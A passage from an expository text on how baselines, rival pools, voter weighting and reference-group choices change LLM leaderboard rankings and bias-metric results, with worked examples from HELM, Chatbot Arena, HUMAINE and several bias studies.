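Estimates of how informative each baseline is, made with only ten prompts and at least three models, correlated above 0.86 with the values from the full data. These estimates always placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

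A middling baseline needs replacing with a stronger model as the field improves, because "middling" describes a model's place among those under test. Each replacement makes the new win rates incomparable with the old ones, as happened between the two versions of AlpacaEval. An evaluator probably can't keep the same baseline for several years and have it stay informative.

Using several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. For pairs of models less than two points apart, WildBench's average over three baselines had a τ of 0.455 with human rankings, while no individual baseline had a τ above zero. However, the average also used three times as many judgments. When *The Progress Illusion* spread AlpacaEval's usual number of judgments over several baselines, agreement did not consistently improve.

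The alternative is to drop the fixed baseline. In a round-robin tournament every model meets every other, and the evaluator fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary AlpacaEval, using Chatbot Arena's ranking as the standard:

| Method | τ without length control | τ with length control |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one baseline | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 0.863 |

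The tournament is modestly better in both columns, correcting a net five of 190 pairs without length control and four with it. Adding length control to the single-baseline version corrects 18 pairs. For AlpacaEval, then, the judge's bias toward long answers caused more error than using a single baseline.

A round robin also needs far more judgments. Xu and colleagues propose a design that needs fewer, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The evaluator first compares a new model with a random model from the leaderboard over the whole set of instructions. It then updates the Bradley–Terry scores, compares the new model with the closest-rated one it hasn't yet been compared with, and repeats. The number of comparisons for each new model grows with the logarithm of the size of the leaderboard. Ranking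 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round robin and 19 for a single baseline. In trials on random subsets of the models, the design's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the round robin's did.

The Swiss design, like the middling baseline, favors close contests because they are the most informative. But it matches each model with opponents near its own level, so no single baseline has to suit the whole field. The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool.

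## The pool of rival models and voters behind a ranking

Many leaderboards score each model against a pool of rivals. A model's position can change when other models join or leave the pool, or when different people vote.

### The mean win rate

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of benchmarks from Stanford University, long ranked models by their mean win rate. For each task, the evaluator finds the share of other models that a given model outscores, then averages these shares over all tasks. A "win" here is a higher score on a whole task, whereas in AlpacaEval it was a judge's preference for one answer.

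Suppose model A outscores model B on the first two of three tasks, and B outscores A on the third. Now add models C and D, which score below both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third.

| Pool | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A still beats B on two tasks of three, and neither model has changed, but B now leads.

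A third model affects the gap between A and B only on tasks where it finishes between them, because there it hands a win to the higher of the two and nothing to the lower. With T tasks and N models,

T(N − 1) × (A's mean win rate − B's) = a − b + Σ (a_r − b_r).

Here a is the number of tasks on which A beats B, and b is the number on which B beats A. For each other model r, a_r is the number of tasks on which the order is A, r, B, and b_r is the number on which it is B, r, A. In the example, the right side is 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Dividing by 3 × 3 gives B a lead of 0.11.

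There is a case for ranking B first, because B never finishes below second and A finishes last once. But how bad that last place looks depends on how many models with scores between A's and B's happened to be included.

### Near-copies on HELM

The top two of the 37 models on HELM's leaderboard were OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that the order of these two depended on whether the pool included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

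Perlitz and colleagues argue that such cases are normal because companies tend to release a model in several sizes. The smaller version usually has the same strengths as the larger one but is slightly worse at everything, so the larger one beats it on every task, while other rivals beat it only on some.

Each near-copy that scores just below A adds *a* to A's side of the formula and nothing to B's. If B outscores A on nine tasks out of ten, and the pool consists of A, B and nine near-copies of A, then A's mean win rate is 0.91 and B's is 0.90. A developer could inflate a model's rank on purpose by submitting many versions of it with one wrong sentence per task, although Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to.

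Skipping a task can also raise a model's rank, because HELM left missing results out of the average. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, below a rival with 0.8 on all three tasks. If the third result is missing, the model averages 0.9 and ranks above the rival.

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on HELM's choice of 16 main tasks, by drawing 1,000 new sets of 16 from the same list, with repeats allowed. The top two models swapped places in 22% of draws. This fell to 14% when they counted each underlying dataset separately instead of grouping them into tasks. They concluded that, for HELM as it stood, "discussing the top model is pointless". The rough order was much more stable, and using only a tenth of the test questions gave nearly the same ranking.

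### HELM's move to mean scores

HELM dropped the mean win rate as its headline figure in March 2025. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) instead ranks 22 models by their mean score over five tasks. It says HELM made the change because the mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and because tiny differences in task scores can invert ranks. HELM's long-context leaderboard (September 2025) and Mai, Taleb and Elhagry's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) also use mean scores.

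The long-context leaderboard publishes every task score, which makes it possible to calculate what the old method would have shown. It covers 11 models and five tasks. GPT-4.1 comes first either way. The next four models by mean score are these (ties count as half a win):

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without the two Llama 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
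| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.720 | – |

Maverick ranks second and GPT-4.1 mini fifth by mean win rate, but they swap places when ranked by mean score. The win-rate order also depends on which models are in the pool. Palmyra X5 ranks above GPT-4.1 mini in the full pool but below it when the two Llama 4 models are removed.

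Both of Stanford CRFM's complaints apply here. On one retrieval task, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214, and each lead of 0.001 counted as a full win. But the four mean scores are also very close, and with only 100 test items per task, they don't establish which model is better.

A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool, but it does depend on the scale of each task's scores. The 11 models range from 0.110 to 0.176 on the summarisation task and from 0.35 to 0.70 on one question-answering task, so the question-answering task can move the average about five times as much. The mean win rate gives the two tasks equal weight, which is an advantage when scores come in different units.

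### What Arrow's theorem implies for benchmarks

The flips above violate a condition from voting theory called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the final order of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. In a benchmark, the tasks or metrics are the voters, because each one ranks the models.

If all four models stay in the pool in the first example but C and D come last on the third task too, A's mean win rate becomes 0.89 and B's becomes 0.78. A leads again, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task.

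Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always returns a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

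Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a fair benchmark ranking is impossible. It shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, and a particular benchmark may never produce that combination. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Beyond Arrow* that the theorem doesn't apply directly to benchmarks, where metrics behave in fairly regular ways. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Mean scores use the size of each difference, so adding a model can't change the order of the existing ones, but the evaluator has to decide that a point on one task is worth a point on another.

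Gordienko and colleagues look for conditions under which majority voting between metrics works: A ranks above B if more metrics favour A. This rule ignores third models by construction, so its only weakness is that it can produce cycles. They prove that it produces none if the metrics' rankings have any one of three structures:

- Single-peaked: the models fit along a line on which each metric has one favourite, and its preference falls off on either side. (The number of metrics must be odd.)
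- Group-separable: every set of three or more models contains a subset that each metric puts entirely above or entirely below the rest. (The number of metrics must again be odd.)
- Nearly unanimous: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

They checked how often this happens on HELM's version of MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. At least one of the three structures held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. Across all individual cases, with or without one of these structures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

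Results depended heavily on the metrics. Three accuracy measures always gave a consistent ranking, as expected, since they nearly duplicate each other. One accuracy measure combined with running time and answer length gave one in 80.84% of cases. Most of the model sets were also small (the 60 random ones had three to five members), and cycles become more likely as models are added. On another collection, OpenML, majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 of 80 datasets, and on 21 more a single model still beat all the others.

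Averaging ranks, which gives the same order as the mean win rate, was less stable. For each MMLU subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by accuracy, running time and answer length, then added one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of two existing models. In world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but its running time fell between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude. These counts come from a search for failures, so they show that such reversals are easy to find but don't measure how often an ordinary new release would cause one.

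### When Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the pool

Bradley–Terry ratings account for each opponent's strength, so a model doesn't gain an advantage by facing weak rivals. If a single scale of strength fits the votes, adding a rival doesn't change the true difference between models A and B, even if the rival is a near-copy of an existing model.

If one scale doesn't fit, the ratings are a compromise, and pairs with more votes have more influence on it. The best-fitting strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number:

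Σ_j n_ij P(i beats j) = W_i,

where n_ij is the number of votes between models i and j, and W_i is the number of votes that i won.

Take the three models from the previous section that fit no single scale: A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 65%. With unlimited votes, A's lead over B on the Elo scale is as follows:

| Who meets whom | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Only A and B meet | +35 points |
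| All three pairs meet equally often | +12 points |
| A and B each meet C four times as often as they meet each other | −12 points |

B overtakes A once each of them meets C more than twice as often as they meet each other. Adding copies of C has the same effect. If all pairs meet equally often, adding one copy of C ties A and B, and adding a second puts B ahead.

The schedule of matches therefore matters, and leaderboards choose it in different ways. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that favours pairs with few votes or uncertain results. If a pair has n votes and its win rate has variance v, the chance of picking it next is proportional to √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)), which is how much one more vote would shrink the standard error. The rule gives precise ratings from fewer votes, and it stops GPT-4.1, by far the most popular model on Scale's chat platform, from dominating the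 comparisons. It also sets the n_ij in the equation above, so when one scale fits badly, the rule affects the final ratings as well as how quickly they converge.

### Retired models and unequal sampling in Chatbot Arena

Models in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) differ greatly in how often they appear and how long they stay. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

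"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly retired 205 of its 243 models, although the official list of retired models named only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source models, which anyone can download. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data. The 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% (an average of about 0.36% each), and the 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9% (about 0.22% each).

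Singh and colleagues argue that retiring models can break the assumptions behind Bradley–Terry ratings. Voters never compare a retired model with models added later, so its rating relative to theirs depends on models that voters have compared with both. If only one such model L remains, the gap between an old model A and a new model B is (A − L) + (L − B), and L has all the problems of a single baseline. If no such model remains, the votes can't show whether A or B is better.

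Another finding is that some large providers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best version this way raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average.

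The organisers have reasons for some of this. Keeping every old model in the Arena would spread the votes thinly, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. In December 2024 the organisers published a policy promising a consistent sampling rate for all models, though Singh and colleagues say they kept seeing disparities. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they say the study began when one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this, and the counts don't depend on it, but it is a reason for more caution about their claims of favouritism.

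They recommend publishing every private result, returning to a sampling rule like Scale AI's (which the Arena's organisers had proposed), and retiring equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the bottom 30% of each. Equal retirement would be fairer to open models, but it wouldn't restore the missing links between old and new models. For that, the Arena would need to keep some older models in circulation.

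### Shared ranks and a few votes

LMArena lets models share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them, so a higher rating doesn't always mean a higher rank. In October 2025, its *Leaderboard Overview* gave rank 1 to both Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1451 points from 54,137 votes, and a version of Claude Opus 4.1, with 1446 points from 21,340 votes.

A five-point lead means that Gemini should win about 50.7% of its votes against Claude, or about 507 in 1,000. Discarding 15 of those wins would put Claude ahead, 493 to 492, so the two models should share a rank.

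A model with fewer votes has a wider margin of error, so it can share a high rank more easily than an equally good model with many votes. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the pool. If one company adds five variants that are clearly better than a given model, that model drops five places even though its rating stays the same.

### How one rating hides disagreement

The people who vote are a comparison group too. Suppose half of all users choose model A over model B 80% of the time, and the other half choose B over A just as often. A and B get equal ratings, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Concluding that the two models are equally good would mislead users in both halves.

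Even when each group's votes fit a Bradley–Terry scale perfectly, the combined votes may not fit any such scale, as with the mixture of code and writing prompts in the previous section. The ratings then depend on which rivals are included and how often each pair is compared.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures this disagreement in LMArena data as the probability that two randomly chosen groups favour opposite models in the same pair, and finds substantial differences between groups. In one set of votes it analyses, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the next largest 4,134, so a simple total would mostly reflect the largest group's preferences.

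Those votes come from HUMAINE, a leaderboard designed to measure such differences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and held a conversation of at least three turns with two anonymous models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. (All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.)

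Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model in the pool, but the order changed with the voters' age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older users in both countries.

On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences must be noise, because each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. But the age, political and ethnic groups are similar in size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the differences are about twice as large for age.

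The age difference is harder to interpret. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked for different things rather than judged the same answers differently. An earlier article from the project, *HUMAINE* (2025), concludes that the group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. That is true of the overall winner, but it doesn't help someone choosing a model for users under 35.

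### Reweighting the voters

HUMAINE's overall ranking is meant to represent the populations of the US and the UK, whoever happened to take part. Its method has three steps:

1. Fit a baseline skill θ_i for each model i, plus an adjustment u for each age, ethnic and political group. The adjustments for one model average zero across the groups on each dimension.
2. Weight the adjustments by each group's share w_g of the census population. The model's adjusted skill is θ_i + (1/√3) Σ w_g u_ig, where the sum runs over all the groups on the three dimensions.
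3. Use the adjusted skills to predict the result of every pairing, and add up each model's expected points, with 1 for a win and ½ for a tie.

Reweighting voters can by itself reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example where voters are grouped only by age, model A's adjusted skill is 0.4 higher than model B's among the youngest voters, the same among the middle group and 0.3 lower among the oldest. A leads by 0.03 when the groups are weighted equally, but B leads by 0.02 when they are weighted to match a population that is 25% young, 35% middle-aged and 40% old.

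The method averages skills rather than votes, and the two can produce different winners. Suppose a third of the population chooses A over B 95% of the time, and the other two thirds choose A 25% of the time. A would get 48% of the votes and lose. Averaging the skills implied by those percentages gives A a 56% chance of winning, because strong preferences count for more on the skill scale. The group differences in HUMAINE are probably too small for this to matter often, but "weighted to the census" doesn't fully specify a result, because it leaves open whether skills or votes were averaged.

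Reweighting also corrects only for what the researchers measured. People who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and census weights don't remove that difference. Because the method adds its adjustments together, it also can't represent a model that appeals to, say, young conservatives but not to young people or conservatives in general.

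The final score still depends on the pool of rivals. The maximum is one point per rival, so it rose from 26 to 27 when the pool grew from 27 models to 28, and a score of 20 fell from 77% of the maximum to 74%. The order of the models depends less on the pool than the score does. If the fitted skills stay the same, a new rival can't reverse the order of two existing models, because the more skilled one has the better expected result against any opponent.

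### Leaderboards that represent minorities

A reweighted ranking is still a single list, and a minority's favourite model may rank low on it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* instead proposes a representation guarantee from the theory of elections, under which no sufficiently large group of users should prefer some excluded model to every model near the top.

Suppose 60% of users like cautious answers and prefer models A1, A2 and A3 to model B, while the other 40% prefer B to all three. B loses every pairing by 60 to 40, so a Bradley–Terry ranking gives the top three places to the cautious models. If a third of users counts as a sufficiently large group, which is a natural threshold for three places, this list breaks the guarantee and B must replace one of the cautious models.

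The proposal also reduces the benefit of entering near-copies of a model. If A1, A2 and A3 are versions of one company's model, that company takes all three places in the ordinary ranking. Under the guarantee, the extra versions can't push out a model that 40% of users prefer.

In simulations with LMArena data, ordinary Bradley–Terry rankings could violate the guarantee, while the algorithms in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* came much closer to meeting it, using only a few comparisons from each user. Users get a varied shortlist and still have to work out which model on it suits them. The evaluator also has to choose how long the list is and how large a group must be to earn a place on it. If the threshold in the example were 45% instead of a third, B would have no claim to a place.

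## The reference group in measures of bias

When a bias test covers only two social groups, each is the reference for the other. With three or more, the evaluator has to choose a reference for each group, and a group can be worse off than one reference and better off than another.

If a model makes errors on 10% of cases from group X, 14% from group Y and 20% from group Z, it serves X best and Z worst. Whether Y is at a disadvantage depends on the reference group, because Y's error rate is higher than X's but lower than Z's.

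### Three families of metrics

Czarnowska and colleagues sort the bias metrics they reviewed into three families. In the formulas below, K is the number of groups, φ_i is the score (here the error rate) on examples about group i, and d is a function that compares scores, usually the absolute difference.

A pairwise comparison metric averages the differences between all pairs of groups:

(1/N) Σ_{i<j} d(φ_i, φ_j), where N = K(K − 1)/2.

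The mean pairwise gap measures how far apart two randomly chosen groups are on average. In the example, the gaps are 4, 6 and 10 points, so their mean is 6.7 points.

A background comparison metric measures each group from a background β_i, which is the reference:

(1/N) Σ_i d(φ(β_i), φ_i), where N = K.

A background comparison tests whether the model treats particular groups differently from some standard, called the background. The background can be all the examples, all the examples outside the group, or the examples about a privileged group. If the three groups have equally many examples, the error rate over all the examples is 14.7%. The groups' error rates differ from it by 4.7, 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points, an average of 3.6.

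A multi-group comparison metric takes in all the scores at once:

d(φ_1, φ_2, …, φ_K).

It shows whether the attribute, such as religion or age, makes any difference. Here d might be the range (10 points in the example) or the standard deviation (5.0).

The same three error rates therefore give a bias of 3.6, 5.0, 6.7 or 10 points. All four figures are correct.

Each family also comes in two versions. The group version computes one score per group over all sentences and compares the scores. The counterfactual version takes one sentence at a time, compares variants that differ only in the group they mention, and averages the results. Suppose a model scores women 10 points higher than men in half the sentences and 10 points lower in the other half. If bias is measured as the absolute difference between scores, the group version gives 0 and the counterfactual version gives 10.

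### Best group, average or everyone else

The table shows how many percentage points each group's error rate lies above (+) or below (−) each of four references. The last two rows assume that X makes up 80% of the population and Y and Z 10% each.

| Reference | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 0 | +4.0 | +10.0 |
| Plain average of the groups (14.7%) | −4.7 | −0.7 | +5.3 |
| Average weighted by group size (11.4%) | −1.4 | +2.6 | +8.6 |
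| Everyone outside the group | −7.0 | +2.9 | +9.6 |

Y is 4 points worse off than the best group, 0.7 points better off than the plain average, and 2.6 points worse off than the weighted average. The sign of the difference depends on which average a paper uses, and the paper might describe either one as "the average".

Only a group in the middle can flip like this. The best group can't be worse than an average of all the groups, and the worst can't be better. If w_X and w_Z are the weights of X and Z, Y's distance from the average is

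4w_X − 6w_Z.

Y is therefore worse off than average whenever X has more than one and a half times the weight of Z. Y's own size doesn't affect whether it is better or worse off than average.

The plain average suits questions about the score of a typical group, and the weighted average those about the score of a typical person. When one group is very large, the weighted average is close to that group's score, so minorities are in effect compared with the majority.

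A different weakness of the plain average is that it depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If the evaluator splits Z into two subgroups that both have a 20% error rate, the plain average rises to 16%, and Y's advantage grows from 0.7 points to 2. If the evaluator splits X instead, the average falls to 13.5%, and Y is half a point worse than average. Neither split changes the weighted average. Near-copies of a model distort a mean win rate in much the same way as these splits distort the plain average.

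Using everyone outside the group as the reference never changes a sign relative to the weighted average. If a group makes up a share w of the population, then

gap from everyone else = gap from the weighted average / (1 − w).

The gap grows by a ninth for Y and Z but becomes five times as large for X. X has the smallest deviation of the three in the third row and the second largest in the fourth, so even switching between these two closely related references can change which group's treatment appears most unusual.

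### When a new error measure changes the reference

Deciding to use "the best group" as the reference doesn't settle which group that is. *As Biased as You Measure* (Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in speaker verification, where software decides whether two recordings come from the same person. One earlier study had found that these systems worked worse for women, and another, using the same dataset, had found that they worked better for women.

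Hutiri and colleagues tested one fixed system on speakers grouped by gender and nationality, and measured its errors by the equal error rate and the minimum detection cost. A system can wrongly accept an impostor or wrongly reject the right person, and a stricter threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. The equal error rate is the rate of each error at the threshold where the two are equally common. The minimum detection cost is the lowest weighted sum of the two error rates at any threshold. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the system does better for that group than on average.

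| Group | Equal error rate | Ratio to average | Minimum detection cost | Ratio to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian women | 2.788% | 0.762 | 0.011 | 0.945 |
| German men | 3.013% | 0.824 | 0.009 | 0.749 |
| Indian men | 3.218% | 0.880 | 0.018 | 1.571 |
| German women | 10.641% | 2.909 | 0.019 | 1.662 |

The best-served group is Australian women by equal error rate and German men by detection cost, so anyone who measures gaps from the best group has to change the reference when they change the error measure. Indian men do 12% better than average by equal error rate but 57% worse than average by detection cost. The choice of reference also matters when the error measure stays fixed, since Indian men's equal error rate is better than average but 0.43 percentage points higher than Australian women's.

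When Hutiri and colleagues set the system's threshold so that one impostor attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, about one in 200 succeeded against Indian men. A bank that had checked only the equal error rate would have concluded that Indian men were among the groups the system favoured.

The study gives no margins of error, so small differences, such as the one between German men and Australian women, may be noise. The best group may also rank first because its test was easier. In a widely used version of the test, between 8% and 17% of the same-speaker pairs, depending on nationality, came from a single recording, which makes them trivial to match. The figures above come from a harder version, on which the system's average equal error rate rose from 2.4% to 3.7%.

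Czarnowska and colleagues found that the bias measured in text classifiers similarly depended on the type of error counted. In one of their tests, sentences about cisgender people showed a prominent bias in false negatives and none in false positives.

### Sums, averages and signs

That result comes from an experiment with three classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Two labelled sentences as positive or negative, and the third identified names of places, people and organisations. For the sentiment classifiers, Czarnowska and colleagues wrote 60 template sentences for each of seven attributes, including religion, age and disability, and filled them with words for different groups. They then computed many published metrics on the same outputs.

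Three of the metrics grew with the number of groups. Two of these, the False Positive and False Negative Equality Differences, add up the groups' distances from the overall error rate without dividing by anything. The third, the Disparity Score, adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. Both mistakes inflate a score by a factor that depends only on how many groups there are:

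| Attribute | Groups | Pairs | Inflation from not dividing | Inflation from dividing pairs by groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 3 | 3 times | none |
| Gender | 8 | 28 | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| Disability | 13 | 78 | 13 times | 6 times |

A model with the same average gap for age and for disability would appear six times as biased about disability as about age on the Disparity Score. When Czarnowska and colleagues corrected the division, all three metrics gave much lower values. The error affected several other papers, which had relied on the two Equality Differences alone.

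Dividing correctly, however, can hide a large gap that affects only one group. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for twelve disability groups and 30% for the thirteenth. The average gap between pairs is only 3.1 percentage points, because 66 of the 78 pairs have no gap. The average distance from the plain average is 2.8 points. A reader would probably take either figure for a mild, general problem, when one group has three times the error rate of the others. Czarnowska and colleagues saw this kind of dilution in the place-name results, which is one reason they advise keeping the group results separate.

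They also recommend using at least one signed metric. Of the 15 metrics they found that can handle more than two groups, 13 discard the sign. In the place-name test, a signed metric showed that the model was less confident recognising the names of the richest countries as places. A reader who saw only an unsigned gap between rich and poor countries might well have assumed the opposite.

However, signed results have to stay separate, because deviations from a plain average always add up to zero. In the X, Y and Z example, the deviations are −4.7, −0.7 and +5.3, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

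### Gaps that come from chance

Dividing correctly removes the inflation from adding up more terms but not the inflation from small samples. If X, Y and Z all had a true error rate of 14% and the evaluator tested 100 cases from each, the best and worst measured error rates would still differ by about 6 percentage points on average. With 1,000 cases each, they would differ by about 2 points.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six common ways to summarise differences between groups, including the range, the average distance from the mean and the variance. All six overstate the true differences. The range is too large because the highest and lowest scores in a sample are partly due to chance. Measures based on distance from an average are too large because random errors push group scores away from it in both directions, and taking absolute values or squares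 stops those errors from cancelling.

Using more groups usually widens the gap that chance alone produces between the highest and lowest group accuracy, because each group is smaller. If a model is right 80% of the time for 5,000 people, whatever group they belong to, the expected gap is about 3 points with five groups of 1,000 and about 28 points with 100 groups of 50. An evaluator who compares a model's bias by age, using a few broad bands, with its bias by language, using dozens of languages, could therefore conclude that language matters more even if neither affects the model's accuracy.

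For the variance, the excess has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of σ_i²,

where σ_i is the standard error of group i's score. Lum and colleagues therefore estimate the average of σ_i² and subtract it. With 100 cases from each of X, Y and Z, the observed variance is 25.3 squared points, and the part due to chance is about 12.3. The corrected standard deviation is 3.6 points instead of 5.0.

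Confidence intervals need a further correction. Evaluators often compute them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data at random and recalculating the result. This resampling adds a second round of random error. In simulations where 100 groups had equal accuracy, neither ordinary 95% intervals for the variance nor intervals with a single correction ever contained the true value of zero. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both rounds of error, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

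The correction can change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the classifier treated the groups equally, because a real disadvantage would be very hard to detect in the smallest age group, which made up only 0.1% of the test data. Dropping small groups would make the statistics tidier, but as Lum and colleagues point out, it would exclude people who may already be marginalised.

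### Opposite biases in PowerBench

Averaging signed differences can hide biases because opposite ones cancel out, while averaging their absolute sizes can make chance variation look like bias. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) had to deal with both problems in *PowerBench*. They sent 24 language models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, requests for help that would shift power between people, such as advice on displacing a superior. They varied the nationality of the user and of the person affected, the language of the request, or whether the user was an AI agent, and recorded when a model refused. Each model saw one version at a time, so it never had to choose between two nationalities.

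For each model, let b be the number of requests that it refused only in the changed version, and c the number that it refused only in the reference version. The signed bias is

(b − c)/(b + c).

The bias score runs from −1 to +1 and excludes every request on which the verdict stayed the same. Suppose one model has b = 30 and c = 10, and another has b = 10 and c = 30. Their biases are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero even though each model treats the two versions quite differently.

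Averaging absolute values gives 0.5 and avoids the cancellation, but an absolute value is almost never zero, even for an unbiased model. If a model changes its verdict on four requests and each change is equally likely to go either way, a three-to-one split gives 0.5, and the expected absolute value is 0.375. The expected value falls to about 0.125 with 40 changes and about 0.08 with 100, so models that rarely change their verdict look the most biased. Martorell and colleagues subtract the value expected by chance from each model's result, which leaves the two models in the example with an excess of about 0.375 each.

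They applied this to requests that set the US against China, or an ally of one against an ally of the other. On requests that shift power, the average excess was 0.14, compared with −0.004 for pairs of neutral countries. The neutral countries differ in every request, so a model's preferences among them cancel out and the result should be close to zero. The neutral pairs are therefore a check on the method and don't show whether models favour some neutral countries over others.

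The measure covers only the requests on which the verdict changed, so an excess of 0.14 doesn't mean that refusal rates differ by 14 points. Refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 points when averaged over all the models and requests.

The cancellation was clearest for language. Averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 points of one another for every type of request. Individual models varied much more across languages, but the order of languages in one model was almost unrelated to the order in another. The researchers measured each model's range as the odds ratio between its most and least refused languages.

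Some language always ranks highest, so the range is positive even without bias. To estimate how large it would be by chance, Martorell and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's eight verdicts on each request among the languages and recomputed the range. The observed odds ratios were between 1.48 and 1.99 times the chance level, depending on the type of request. A person who writes to a particular model in a particular language may therefore face a real disadvantage that the average over models doesn't show.

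Biases can also cancel within a single comparison. The main nationality test swaps the two sides, so an American user asking about a Chinese rival becomes a Chinese user asking about an American one. When the researchers estimated the effects of the user's and the target's country separately, they found models refused more often if either person came from China or one of its allies. On the control requests, which shift no power, these two effects cancelled, so the swap showed no bias.

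Researchers must also choose how to weight the models, as with X, Y and Z. Martorell and colleagues also weighted the models by their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. With these weights, models refused requests to take power from someone more often in Hindi and French than in English. But GPT-5.6 Luna alone had 40% of the weight, and the effect largely disappeared without that model.

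The reference group is less obvious in the test of AI agents. Among the power-shifting requests on which the verdict changed, 71% to 76% of the changes went against the agent. This result compares users who identify themselves as AI agents with users in the original requests, who don't identify themselves. The researchers describe it as a comparison with human users because they assume, plausibly, that models take an unidentified user to be a person.

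### The words that stand for a group

To measure bias in a model that processes text, evaluators choose words to represent each social group, and other words might give a different result. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such word lists from 18 influential papers on bias. Most of those papers studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Evaluators measure bias by checking, for example, whether words for women lie closer to unpleasant words than words for men do.

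Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained one set of embeddings on reviews of romance novels and another on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews, so the scholar's conclusion about the two genres would depend on the choice of list.

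The lists differ in what they represent. One contains pronouns and general words such as "woman" and "she". Another contains roles such as "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third has occupations and social types such as "nanny" and "socialite". An author could describe each of them as a list of female words, but a negative attitude towards socialites isn't the same as a negative attitude towards women.

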